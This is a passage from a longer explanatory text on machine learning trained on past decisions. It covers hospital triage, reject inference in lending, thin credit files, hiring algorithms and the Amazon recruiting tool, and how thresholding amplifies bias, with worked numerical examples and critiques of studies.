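The recorded rates are accurate, and a hospital that keeps treating patients the same way could use them to forecast deaths. Using them to decide whom to send home would be dangerous, because patients with asthma could lose the treatment that kept their death rate low. Removing asthma from the features may not help, since a model could infer it from an inhaler prescription.

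As with care programmes, the hospital needs a counterfactual prediction, the risk without treatment. The risk under past treatment changes whenever treatment does, even if patients stay the same. Liu and colleagues cite a warning by Koepke and Robinson about "zombie predictions" in criminal justice, in which a model trained before a reform keeps overestimating the risk of people who now get more support. A hospital might also want to know who would benefit most from treatment. In the table, intensive care saves 15 lives per 100 patients with asthma and 7.5 per 100 without, so ranking patients by benefit gives the same order as ranking them by untreated risk. The rankings would differ if some patients were likely to die whatever the hospital did, because their untreated risk is high but treatment would help them little.

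Guerdan and colleagues estimate the risk without treatment by weighting untreated patients. This works only if the recorded features explain who got treated and some patients of every kind went untreated. The 10% of asthma patients who didn't go to intensive care might well have been the mildest cases. If their death rate was 8% instead of 20%, asthma would still look protective after the correction.

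If a hospital sends every asthma patient to intensive care, its records contain no untreated cases, and more years of records under the same routine won't add any. Few doctors would agree to a trial that withheld the treatment. An estimate of how these patients would fare without it would have to come from medical knowledge or from a hospital with a different routine.

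## Lending: learning only from approved borrowers

Lenders don't know whether applicants who received no loan would have repaid one, and these applicants can far outnumber borrowers. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses data on 390,644 applications to the online lender LendingClub in 2012. The company issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 (16%) ended in default. If all the applicants had received loans, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2% to 89%, because nobody knows how many of the other 337,277 would have defaulted.

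### How a lender builds a scorecard

A *scorecard* is a model that turns a loan application into points. An analyst takes past loans and labels each one "good" if the borrower repaid or "bad" if the borrower fell far behind, often by more than 90 days. She divides each feature into ranges, such as no late payments, one, or several, and fits a logistic regression that predicts the label from the ranges. She then rescales the weights into points, so that

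score = a + b × ln(odds of repayment)

With b at about 28.9, every additional 20 points doubles the odds. If 600 points mean odds of 30 to 1, a default risk of 3.2%, then 620 points mean 60 to 1, or 1.6%. The bank approves everyone above a chosen cutoff. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) builds two scorecards from a public set of 150,000 records. In these data, a higher monthly income is associated with a lower risk of default, and past payments 30 to 59 days late are associated with a higher one.

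Lenders have application forms for the people they refuse but no repayment labels, and even the features on file may not match those of borrowers. Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025) note in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* that LendingClub's public files have 151 features for approved applicants and nine for refused ones. The loan amount for refused applicants is the sum they requested, while for borrowers it may be a smaller sum set by the credit department. A model trained on both files could partly learn which file a person came from.

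### Filling in the missing outcomes

*Reject inference* means estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. It is typically the last stage of building a scorecard, according to *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020).

Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants, of whom 600 are employees and 400 are self-employed. Its old scorecard approves all the employees and refuses all the self-employed. Loan officers overrule it for 40 self-employed applicants after looking at their order books, but don't record what the books showed. Sixty of the employees default, and so do six of the 40 self-employed borrowers. If the bank had also lent to the other 360 self-employed applicants, 72 would have defaulted. The true risk among the self-employed is therefore 19.5% (78 of 400). If the bank makes money on any loan with a risk below 25%, it should lend to them.

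The crudest approach is to score the refused applicants and label everyone beyond some cutoff a defaulter. If the bank reuses the scorecard and cutoff that led it to refuse the 360 self-employed applicants, it labels all of them defaulters. The training data then show 366 defaulters among 400 self-employed people, although nobody observed 360 of those defaults. The new scorecard estimates their risk at 91.5%, and the bank refuses them again. If the officers also stop making exceptions, every self-employed applicant in the next round will be labelled a defaulter, and the estimated risk will rise to 100%. *Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract, warns that such methods might amplify unfair bias if protected groups are over-represented among the refused.

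A cutoff rule assumes that the score separates good applicants from bad ones without error, and it can also underestimate risk. A model trained only on approved borrowers would estimate the risk for the self-employed at 15% (6 of 40). With a cutoff at 50%, all 360 refused applicants would count as good, and the estimate would drop to 1.5% (6 of 400).

*Parcelling* is less drastic. The analyst sorts everyone into bands by predicted risk, takes the default rate among the approved in each band, and multiplies it by a factor for the extra risk of the refused. She then labels that share of the refused as defaulters, picking them at random. With a factor of 1.5, the 15% default rate becomes 22.5%, so she labels 81 of the 360 refused as defaulters. The estimated risk for all the self-employed is then about 22%, and the bank would lend to them. Parcelling requires the analyst to know the factor.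 The correct value here is 1.33, but she can't work that out from the bank's records.

*Reweighting*, also called augmentation, uses only observed outcomes. The bank estimates each borrower's chance of approval and weights the borrower by the inverse of that chance. One in ten self-employed applicants got a loan, so each of the 40 who did counts ten times. This raises the estimated default rate among all applicants from 10.3% to 12%, closer to the true 13.8%. But the estimate for the self-employed stays at 15% because it still comes from the same 40 people. Reweighting assumes that outcomes are missing at random, with no role for the unrecorded order books. Banasik and Crook (2007) point out in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* that, under this assumption, a model of the right shape has no bias to remove, and the weights probably just make it less precise. The weights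 can help if the model is too simple, for example a straight line where the true relationship curves.

A selection model of the kind the economist James Heckman introduced in the 1970s tries to account for what the loan officers saw. It fits two equations together:

- tendency to be approved = f(X) + u
- tendency to default = g(X) + v

Here u and v stand for everything about approval and default, respectively, that the recorded features don't explain. A full order book raises u and lowers v, so the two are negatively correlated. Applicants who were approved even though their features made approval unlikely must have had a high u. If they also default less than their features suggest, the model estimates a negative correlation and raises its estimate of risk for refused applicants. The usual version assumes that u and v are normally distributed, and in practice it needs some feature that affects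 approval but not default. If the bank always followed its scorecard exactly, u is zero for everyone and the model can't estimate the correlation.

Another way to handle unrecorded information needs the opposite kind of feature, one that predicts repayment but had no separate influence on the lender's decision. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, found no usable feature of this kind in two credit-scoring applications. A lender trying to predict repayment will already have used whatever predicts it.

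In *self-learning*, a model trained on approved borrowers scores the refused applicants and labels only those it is most confident about. The analyst adds these to the training data, retrains the model and repeats the process. The method assumes that confident predictions are usually correct, which is doubtful for people unlike any past borrower. An early mistake also becomes training data for later rounds.

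### A test on loans approved at random

Most studies of reject inference have tested their scorecards only on approved borrowers. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) tested theirs on 1,967 applications that Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved at random, including ones it would normally refuse. The training data covered 39,579 approved and 18,047 refused applications, with 2,409 features each. A loan counted as bad if the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row.

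Of the normally approved loans, 39% were bad, compared with 66% of the randomly approved ones. Monedo historically approved 20% to 40% of applications, which implies that roughly 73% to 84% of the people it refused would have defaulted. The company was right that refused applicants were riskier, but roughly 16% to 27% of them would have repaid.

Kozodoi and colleagues also designed a version of self-learning. It first discards the refused applicants who least resemble past borrowers, because predictions for them are unreliable, and those who most resemble past borrowers, because they add little. A simple logistic regression then labels the clearest cases, adding more bad ones than good, and a more powerful model trains on the result. The process stops when the scorecard no longer improves on a test set that includes refused applicants.

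The table gives results on the randomly approved loans. The last column is the share of bad loans if the lender approves the safest 20% to 40% of applicants, averaged over that range.

| Method | Pairwise score | Bad loans among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore refused applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all refused as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Score cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
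| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Heckman-type model, best version | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| New self-learning method | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Labelling every refused applicant as bad did by far the most damage, even though the label was correct for most of them. The standard methods made almost no difference. The new method cut the bad-loan rate by 1.8 percentage points, and Kozodoi and colleagues themselves call the potential of reject inference modest. The Heckman-type model may have had little to correct, because Monedo's approvals were fully automated. In simulations, it did best when people had overruled the scorecard in more than 20% of cases.

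Banasik and Crook had found even less to gain at another lender, which occasionally accepted nearly everyone to collect data. Its normal policy would have approved two-thirds of applicants, and nearly 30% of those turned out bad. A scorecard built only on that two-thirds predicted everyone's repayment as well as one built on all applicants, presumably because the group already included many bad risks to learn from. Reject inference is more useful where lenders are strict. In the simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, self-learning helped when the lender approved fewer than 20% of applicants.

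### Why tests on approved borrowers look too good

The missing outcomes distort evaluation more than training. In the example of 1,000 applicants, 10.3% of those approved defaulted. If the bank took this as a forecast and began approving everybody, 13.8% would default, because the applicants it had rejected were riskier than those it had approved. The gap was much larger in one simulation, where a test on approved borrowers predicted that 1.4% of new loans would go bad and 21% did.

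Kozodoi and colleagues propose adding rejected applicants to the test set with provisional outcomes. If an applicant's old score implied a 70% risk of default, their method labels that person a defaulter in about 70% of random draws and a good borrower in the rest. It then measures the new scorecard's performance on each draw and averages the results. On the Monedo data, the typical error in the predicted share of bad loans fell from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3, and the error in the pairwise score fell from 0.123 to 0.011.

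This procedure relies on the old scores being roughly right, but in the simulations it beat testing on approved borrowers even when the scores were badly corrupted. It could still mislead a lender whose old scorecard was wrong about one group. If that scorecard wrongly gave the self-employed a 90% risk of default, any new scorecard that approved them would do worse on the test.

Better evaluation is worth most when a lender decides how many people to approve, since a lender that underestimates defaults will approve too many. Kozodoi and colleagues calculated that using better evaluation to choose the approval rate would add $29.27 per loan, compared with $2.97 for the new self-learning method. They describe the larger gain as a profit improvement of about 8%, but $29.27 is 7.8% of the average loan of $375, so the percentage seems to be a share of the amount lent. The paper also gives a maximum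 gain of 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 per loan, so the exact size of the gain is unclear. All these figures are calculated rather than observed, and they assume average interest of about 17%. The per-loan figures also assume that the lender loses half the debt on each default.

On the same terms, a loan with a 66% chance of default loses about $80 on average. Monedo's 1,967 random approvals would then have cost nearly $160,000, which helps explain why so few lenders have data like this.

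### Choosing whom to label, and how to judge the result

Ribeiro and Raimundo's method, CI-EX, is also a cautious form of self-learning. In each round, a refused applicant can be labelled "good" only if they resemble past borrowers who repaid and the model ranks them among the most likely to repay. The reverse applies to the label "bad". Everyone else waits for a later round and may never get a label. A version of the work, *Balancing Performance and Inclusion*, was part of the 2026 programme of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

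They judge it partly by *kickout*, a measure from *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019). Suppose a scorecard trained without refused applicants approves 1,000 past borrowers, 100 of them bad. A new scorecard ranks these borrowers together with refused applicants, and some of the borrowers are no longer approved. If 40 bad and 90 good borrowers drop out, the new scorecard has removed 40% of the bad and 10% of the good. Kickout is the difference, 0.3. Removing borrowers at random would give a kickout of about zero.

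CI-EX consistently beat older methods on kickout and stayed competitive on the pairwise score, although a gain on one generally came with a loss on the other. Neither measure covers the previously refused applicants who would replace the rejected borrowers, because nobody knows whether those applicants would repay. A high kickout is therefore weaker evidence than a good result on randomly approved loans.

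### Thin credit files

Lenders can also find it hard to judge applicants they have little information about. Someone with one credit card and a year of history has a *thin file*. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied how thin files affect mortgage applicants in the United States. They linked anonymised credit reports for 50 million people with property records, lender data and a marketing database. They estimated income with a credit bureau's formula and inferred ethnicity from names and addresses.

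To make up for the missing outcomes, Blattner and Nelson looked at applicants' other debts. Someone who fails to get a mortgage may still have a car loan or a credit card, and more than 90% of applicants had at least one other loan product. An applicant counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any of these within two years. By this measure, the pairwise score of VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for the rest.

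Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts on file. The pairwise score was 0.72 for people with that few accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Thin credit files, past defaults and a lack of different kinds of loan accounted for roughly half of the gap in accuracy. The rest was concentrated among people who had never defaulted, and Blattner and Nelson suggest that a first default may be harder to predict for people with unstable incomes.

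A noisy score can cost a good applicant a loan even if it is right on average. Suppose creditworthiness has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and a lender approves anyone it expects to be above 60. A sensible lender moves from the average towards the applicant's score by the fraction

variance of creditworthiness / (variance of creditworthiness + variance of the noise)

If the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the fraction is 100/125, or 0.8. An applicant who scores 70 then has an expected creditworthiness of 66 and gets the loan. If the noise is 2.2 times as large, which is Blattner and Nelson's estimate for minority applicants relative to others, the fraction falls to 0.45. The same score of 70 now gives an expected 59, and the lender refuses. (If the lender's threshold were below the average, noise would tend to raise approvals instead.)

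Blattner and Nelson built a fuller model of this kind to estimate the effect of equally precise scores. To learn about borrowers on the margin of approval, they used the fact that banks lend more freely just before regulators examine their lending in poorer areas. Approval rates were about 35% for minority applicants and over 50% for others. They estimated that equal precision would raise the minority rate by eight percentage points, closing about half of the gap, and that nearly half of the increase would come from fewer mistaken refusals. The paper's main finding, that equal precision would roughly halve disparities in approval and in the misallocation of credit, fits minority applicants much better than poor ones, whose approval rate would rise by only 0.8 points. Blattner and Nelson also assume perfect competition between lenders and no change in the groups' underlying default risks.

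### What a better algorithm cannot supply

Blattner and Nelson tested whether better modelling would close the accuracy gap. They trained new models, some with hundreds of features, on 364,979 applicants. Fitting separate models for each group made no real difference to the gap, and neither did giving the groups equal weight in training.

Suppose 200 people have identical thin credit files, but half have a 10% risk of default and half have a 30% risk. Any algorithm must give all 200 the same score, and the best estimate it can give is 20%. Reject inference, which assigns guessed outcomes to refused applicants, doesn't help because the guesses add no new facts about them. The missing credit history would have to come from somewhere else, and refusing a loan removes one chance for the applicant to build it.

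Lenders have therefore turned to *alternative data*, such as bank transactions, which exist for people who have never borrowed. *Driving Financial Inclusion Through Advanced Scoring with Alternative Data* (2025) reports that a logistic regression could outperform credit bureau scores for high-risk borrowers, and that transaction data added information about spending and income stability. This is encouraging, but the scorecard also used parcelling, and higher average accuracy does not necessarily narrow the gap between groups. The gap did not shrink when Blattner and Nelson added records of payday loans, which ordinary credit reports often omit.

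*AI-BAAM* (2025) used bank statements to score small firms in Malaysia. It then scored the refused applicants with the existing model, found that none was low-risk, and takes this as a sign that the refusals rested on genuine risk. But the result shows only that the model's scores match the refusals, and they could both be wrong about the same firms. A lender could test this by using bank statements to score a random sample of applicants with thin files, lending to all of them, and comparing the scores with their repayments.

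## Hiring: learning from recruiters' choices

Employers make several decisions about an applicant, whereas lenders usually make one. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) describes hiring at a large American company that recruits consultants, financial analysts and data scientists. Each opening attracts about 200 applications. Recruiters read them and reject 95% without an interview. The remaining applicants have a first interview, often about an invented business problem, and those who do well return to meet the people they might work for. The hiring team then votes on whether to make an offer. About one interviewee in ten is hired, so 2,000 applications lead to roughly 100 first interviews and 10 hires.

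### Four possible labels

An employer that wants a model to choose whom to interview can take its label from any stage of this funnel:

| Label | Who has one | Habit it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | Every applicant | What recruiters look for when they skim a CV |
| Offered a job | Interviewees | Interviewers' idea of a good candidate |
| Hired | Interviewees | The same, plus whatever makes candidates accept or decline, such as the firm's pay |
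| Performed well | Employees | How managers rate their staff |

The later labels are closer to what the employer wants, but fewer applicants have them, and every earlier decision has shaped that group. Many more applicants have the first label, but it is based on little scrutiny. Li and colleagues cite a study in which recruiters for software jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each CV.

The employer also has to decide what to do about applicants who never got an interview. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups. Recruiters interview 100 people from group A, of whom 20 get an offer, and 50 from group B, of whom 15 get an offer. The same records then support opposite conclusions:

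| Label | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 10% | 5% |
| Offered a job, counting everyone without an interview as 0 | 2% | 1.5% |
| Offered a job, interviewees only | 20% | 30% |

A model trained on either of the first two labels would favour group A, and a model trained on the third would favour group B. If recruiters demanded more of group B, the third label can produce the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth describe. Their theorems compare models trained on the choices of more and less biased recruiters, so they don't show that any of these models would treat group B better than the recruiters did. Conversely, if recruiters set a lower standard for a group to help it, its interviewees will do worse on average, and a model trained on the third label may disfavour the group.

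The fairest label isn't always the most profitable. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) makes a theoretical comparison between a model trained on accepted applicants to predict who is qualified and a model that predicts whom the recruiter accepts. The first earns the firm more when the recruiter is mildly prejudiced, and the second earns more when the prejudice is strong.

The best-known hiring model to fail is an experimental tool that Amazon began building in 2014. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reports that the team built 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. The models marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon's engineers made the models neutral to these terms but couldn't be sure that other terms wouldn't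 have the same effect. For instance, the models favoured verbs such as "executed", which were more common on male engineers' CVs. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it didn't dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

A shortage of women among the applicants can't fully explain the penalty on the word "women's". If men and women had succeeded at the same rate, the word would not have predicted failure. Either women had succeeded less often or the models rewarded similarity to past CVs. Knowing which label the models were trained on would settle this, but Dastin's report doesn't give it. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs.

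### How inconsistent recruiters can help an algorithm

Recruiters can be inconsistent as well as biased, and a model can learn from the inconsistency. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, imagines a recruiter who can interview only one of two candidates. The type 1 candidate would pass the interview with probability p₁ and the type 0 candidate with a lower probability, p₀. The recruiter earns a reward r if the interviewee passes, but has a bias b in favour of type 0. A random shock η, caused by something like the weather or a football result, can push the choice either way. The recruiter interviews the type 1 candidate if

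r × p₁ + η > r × p₀ + b

Let p₁ be 0.6, p₀ 0.3, r 1 and b 0.5. Without a shock, the recruiter compares 0.6 with 0.8 and chooses type 0. A shock has to exceed 0.2 to reverse that choice. The share of choices reversed, q, is 40% if shocks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8, and 20% if the standard deviation is 0.24.

The algorithm in Cowgill's model trains on job offers, and everyone without an interview counts as 0. It therefore learns a success rate of q × p₁ for type 1 and (1 − q) × p₀ for type 0, then always picks the type with the higher rate.

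| | Erratic recruiter (q = 0.4) | Steady recruiter (q = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned success rate, type 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Learned success rate, type 0 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Algorithm's choice | Type 1 | Type 0 |
| Interviewees who pass under the recruiter | 42% | 36% |
| Interviewees who pass under the algorithm | 60% | 30% |

The erratic recruiter in effect ran an experiment on type 1 candidates, and the algorithm benefits from the results. The steady recruiter provided too few examples, so the algorithm copies that recruiter's bias. It does more harm than the recruiter did, because it also eliminates the 20% of cases in which a type 1 candidate got lucky.

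The algorithm corrects the bias only if q is above p₀ / (p₀ + p₁), which is one third here. When the candidates differ less, the recruiter's choices must be more random. If p₁ were 0.35, q would have to exceed 46%, which is nearly a coin toss. Even the algorithm trained on the erratic recruiter's choices underestimates type 1's advantage, because it learns a ratio of 0.24 to 0.18 when the true ratio is two to one. Cowgill also points out that models fit the historical data best when recruiters are biased and perfectly consistent. A team that wants a good fit will therefore tend to choose the settings where a model can improve decisions least.

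The algorithm picks up the steady recruiter's bias largely because the label treats a missing interview as a failed one. In Cowgill's model the shocks are unrelated to ability, so the pass rates among interviewees are correct. An algorithm trained only on interviewees would learn 0.6 and 0.3 from either recruiter, as long as it had enough examples of type 1.

Biased interviewers are harder to deal with. Suppose they pass only half of the type 1 candidates who deserve to pass. The recorded pass rate for type 1 then falls to 0.3, the same as for type 0, and even choosing interviewees at random would not reveal that type 1 is better.

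### Interviews by coin toss

Cowgill also ran a field experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers in one location. The company had trained an algorithm on four years of applications to predict who would get an offer, using the words on the CV but generally no names or demographic data. As in his model, the label was 0 for everyone who had not received an offer.

Over about a year the algorithm scored some 40,000 applications and flagged about 800 as having at least a 10% chance of an offer. A computerised coin toss then gave half of the 800 an automatic interview. The other half, and everyone the algorithm hadn't flagged, went through the usual human screening. Recruiters and interviewers didn't know about the experiment, and the automatic interviews looked like a screener's choice in the database.

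Human screeners approved about 50% of the flagged candidates for interviews. Automatic interviews raised the share interviewed by 30 percentage points, and the remaining 20% had withdrawn. A coin toss had split the candidates into two similar halves, so the pass rate for those whom only the machine chose can be calculated without knowing which individuals the screeners would have rejected. If each half had 400 people, the automatic half would have had 120 extra interviews. Dividing its extra offers by its extra interviews gives a pass rate of 37% for these candidates.

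These candidates were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than candidates whom both the machine and the screeners had approved. According to the paper's abstract, they were also 18% more likely to accept an offer. They were 12% less likely to show evidence of a competing offer when they negotiated, so other employers may have been overlooking them too. Interviewers gave them higher marks for cultural fit and leadership, but not for general aptitude.

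The coin toss makes this strong evidence that the screeners were rejecting good candidates. The details are less certain. With about 120 extra interviews, a 37% pass rate means only about 44 extra offers. The 2020 draft gives the advantage in accepting offers as 18% in one place and about 15% in another, and some comparisons still have an X where the number should be. Cowgill attributes the gains to candidates whom screeners had judged inconsistently in the past, as his model predicts, but the draft's section on the role of noise has a heading but no text. His November 2023 CV still lists the study as a working paper.

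### Interviewing people in order to learn about them

An employer that adopts such an algorithm may lose the inconsistency in recruiters' choices that made the algorithm useful, because the algorithm treats identical CVs identically. Keeping recruiters involved may not restore it. When Cowgill's screeners knew the machine had picked a candidate, they agreed with its choice in 85% of cases, compared with 60% when they judged independently. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), an experiment on CV screening, participants' choices closely followed an AI's recommendations, whichever racial group the recommendations favoured.

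The alternative is *exploration*, which means deliberately choosing some uncertain candidates to learn how they turn out. Li and colleagues tested a method called *upper-confidence-bound selection*. It ranks candidates by an optimistic estimate of their chances:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

Suppose Anna has a common background for the job. The firm has interviewed 300 people like her and hired 36, or 12%. Ben has an unusual background, and the firm has interviewed 40 people like him and hired four, or 10%. The standard error of the hiring rate is 1.9 percentage points for Anna's group and 4.7 for Ben's.

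| | Predicted chance | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 12% | 1.9 points | 15.7% |
| Ben | 10% | 4.7 points | 19.3% |

Ordinary supervised learning would choose Anna, and the exploring algorithm chooses Ben. Suppose the firm then interviews 60 more people like Ben. If it hires only three of them, the total is seven hires from 100 interviews, the score for people like Ben falls to 12%, and Anna moves ahead. If it hires 12, the predicted chance rises to 16%, and people like Ben rank above Anna even without the bonus.

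Real applicants differ in dozens of ways, so Li and colleagues measured uncertainty by how unusual a person's recorded features were:

uncertainty = √[(x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]

Here x is the list of the applicant's features, x̄ is the average list, and V measures how much the features vary in the training data. The uncertainty is large for someone who differs from the average in ways the firm has rarely seen, and it shrinks as V grows with new interviews. The formula doesn't single out race or gender, so someone with a rare degree can get a bonus too.

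### Testing the algorithms on past applications

The data covered 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019. Li and colleagues trained a supervised model and an exploration model on the 2,617 people who got interviews in the first two years, using whether each person was hired as the label. They left out applicants who weren't interviewed to avoid confusing a recruiter's decision with the applicant's quality. Both models then chose among the 39,947 later applicants in a simulation, filling as many interview slots as the recruiters had.

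| | Recruiters | Supervised learning | With exploration bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic interviewees | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Female interviewees | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Interviewees hired | 10% | 32% (estimated) | 27% (estimated) |

About 13% of the applicants were Black or Hispanic. The supervised model had the highest yield but cut their share of interviews by more than half. The exploring model more than doubled their share, with a slightly lower yield, possibly because it tried candidates it was uncertain about.

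The yields for the algorithms are estimates because many of the people they selected never had an interview. Li and colleagues checked these estimates in three ways. The first compared each algorithm with a model of the recruiters' preferences, using only people who had interviews. When the supervised model and the recruiter model disagreed, the firm hired 17% to 20% of the candidates the supervised model favoured and 5% to 8% of those the recruiter model favoured. This check doesn't require guesses about missing outcomes, but it can't show whether the recruiters were right to screen out the other 95%.

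The next check, which produced the 32% and 27% figures, reweighted the interviewees to resemble the applicants the algorithms chose, as lenders do with approved borrowers. Information that recruiters had but the data lacked could make the results unreliable. Recruiters had little of it, because they never met applicants and saw little beyond the standard online form, although they could see the name of a university where the data had only its rank.

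Like the comparison of judges, the last check relied on random assignment, in this case of applications to stricter and more lenient screeners. If screeners could recognize good candidates from something not in the data, the few applicants approved by strict screeners should have done better in interviews, but they did not. Among applicants who got an interview only because their screener was lenient, those with high scores from either algorithm were more likely to be hired. In this group, applicants with high exploration scores were also more likely to be Black or Hispanic, while those with high supervised scores were less likely to be.

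Together, these checks are fairly convincing evidence that the firm could have chosen better interviewees by its own standard. They are weaker evidence about exploration over time, because no one used the algorithm in practice. It could learn only from people whom the recruiters had also interviewed, and the data show no clear sign that either model learned. In a simulation in which Black applicants' chances of being hired steadily rose, the exploring model detected the change much sooner than the supervised one.

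Li and colleagues also tried two simpler policies. Hiding race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model lowered the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' share, with a small loss in yield. A supervised model with a quota to match the mix of applicants in every batch of 100 had a yield of only about 10%. The number of strong minority candidates varies between batches, so the quota forced the model to select weak minority candidates in some batches and pass over strong ones in others.

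### Why supervised learning widened access in one firm and narrowed it in the other

Cowgill's algorithm didn't explore either, yet he reports that it increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, people without a referral and graduates of non-elite colleges. His findings conflict with those of Li and colleagues on race but not on gender, since their supervised model also chose more women than the recruiters did. Cowgill's draft gives no figures on race in the section meant for results by group.

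The experiments also differed in design. Cowgill's algorithm could only add interviews, so no candidate lost one because of a low score. Li and colleagues' model replaced the recruiters completely, and every person it added displaced someone else. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Li and colleagues' supervised scores also favoured fewer Black and Hispanic applicants among the borderline cases.

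The choice of label doesn't explain the difference either. Cowgill's algorithm counted people without interviews as failures, which should make a model copy recruiters' bias more closely than training on interviewees alone. The difference also can't be due to Black and Hispanic candidates declining offers. When Li and colleagues replaced "hired" with "offered a job", the Black and Hispanic share of the candidates the supervised model selected fell further, to under 2%.

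A more likely cause is what happened in the interviews. Black and Hispanic applicants made up under 5% of the people the firm hired. If they were about 9% of interviewees throughout, they were at most about half as likely as other interviewees to get the job. A supervised model with race among its features would learn this difference and apply it to new applicants. The data don't show whether the difference came from the interviewers' judgement, the candidates' preparation or the recruiters' choice of whom to interview. But the exploring model's estimated yield suggests that the firm had overlooked many good Black and Hispanic applicants.

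Another possible explanation, based on Cowgill's theory, is that his company's screeners were erratic enough to reveal good unconventional candidates and the other firm's were not. But the recruiters in Li and colleagues' data also seem to have been very erratic. A screener at the 75th percentile of leniency approved 50% more applicants than one at the 25th, and the recruiters' preferences had almost no relation to who was eventually hired. Their choices may still have been too consistent about race, a possibility that Cowgill raises for his own model. The results may also differ because Cowgill's algorithm read the text of the CV and trained on several hundred thousand applications, whereas Li and colleagues' algorithm used broad categories and a few thousand interviews. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so each explanation remains conjecture.

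### Whether the people hired were good at the job

Both studies count a candidate as successful if the firm said yes. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as a test of whether algorithms improve decisions by the firm's own criteria. Those criteria can depend on who applies them. Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues had people in the United States and India grade the same recorded job interviews. *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring* (2022) reports that scores can differ systematically with the characteristics of the grader. (Some of the team worked for the company that supplied the interviews and reviewed the paper.) A model trained on such grades would learn the graders' preferences.

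Recruiters also try to anticipate other people's decisions. In a later field experiment with Patryk Perkowski, Cowgill found that when recruiters decided whom to call back, they gave about two-thirds of the weight to the employer's likely behavior and one-third to managing the yield of accepted offers. An "interviewed" label can therefore reflect a recruiter's guess about the hiring manager's prejudices, even if the recruiter doesn't share them.

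The evidence on later job performance is encouraging but limited. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in their training data. Among these employees, the people recruiters had been keenest to interview were, if anything, less likely to get a top rating or a promotion. The algorithms' scores were positively related to top ratings, though not always statistically significantly. These results don't support the idea that recruiters were giving up easy hires to find better employees. But managers' ratings are also judgements, and 296 people who passed every earlier stage can't represent all applicants.

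Cowgill measured productivity by the amount of code each engineer added or deleted per day, which doesn't depend on a manager's opinion. On this measure, the machine-only hires were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. Good engineers often write less code, so the number of lines is a doubtful proxy. Still, colleagues had to review each contribution, the company didn't reward volume, and counting deleted lines gave a similar result. The sample was again small, about 38 people if 87% of the 44 or so extra offers led to a hire, as the draft's acceptance rate implies.

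Measures of employees' work can't show whether interviewers rejected good candidates. If interviewers favour people who talk confidently, both kinds of algorithm will learn to favour them too. Many of the people hired may turn out to be good engineers, but the company would never see the code that the quieter candidates would have written.

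## How models amplify the patterns they learn

In Cowgill's model of hiring, a steady recruiter preferred one type of candidate 80% of the time, and an algorithm trained on those choices preferred that type 100% of the time. A model can amplify a pattern like this from its first day of use. Retraining can amplify it further, because the model's own decisions have by then shaped the data.

### From a 60% preference to a 100% rule

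Suppose managers chose between many pairs of equally good candidates, one of type A and one of type B, and picked A in 60% of the pairs. A well-trained model will correctly estimate a 60% chance that a manager would pick A. But an employer needs a decision, and the usual rule is to take the more likely option, so the model picks A in every pair.

*Thresholding* turns a probability into a decision by comparing it with a cutoff. Always picking A agrees with the managers in 60% of pairs, and no other rule does better. Picking A at random 60% of the time would preserve the managers' overall share but agree with them in only 52% of pairs (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A team that looks for the most accurate rule will therefore choose to always pick A, which amplifies the managers' preference from 60% to 100%.

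Better information weakens the effect. Suppose one candidate is clearly stronger in half of the pairs, A as often as B, and the managers always pick the stronger one. They then choose A in 55% of all pairs, and the model chooses A in 75%. If nine in ten pairs have a clearly stronger candidate, the managers choose A in 51% of all pairs and the model in 55%.

*Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. Even if a model's probabilities are right on average, always choosing the most likely answer can inflate the share of the most common one. The inflation can't exceed the average probability the model gives to wrong answers. When all the pairs are equal, that limit is 48 percentage points and the inflation is 40. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that when the features barely separate two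 classes, the best possible classifier may predict the more common class nearly every time, even if it is only slightly more common.

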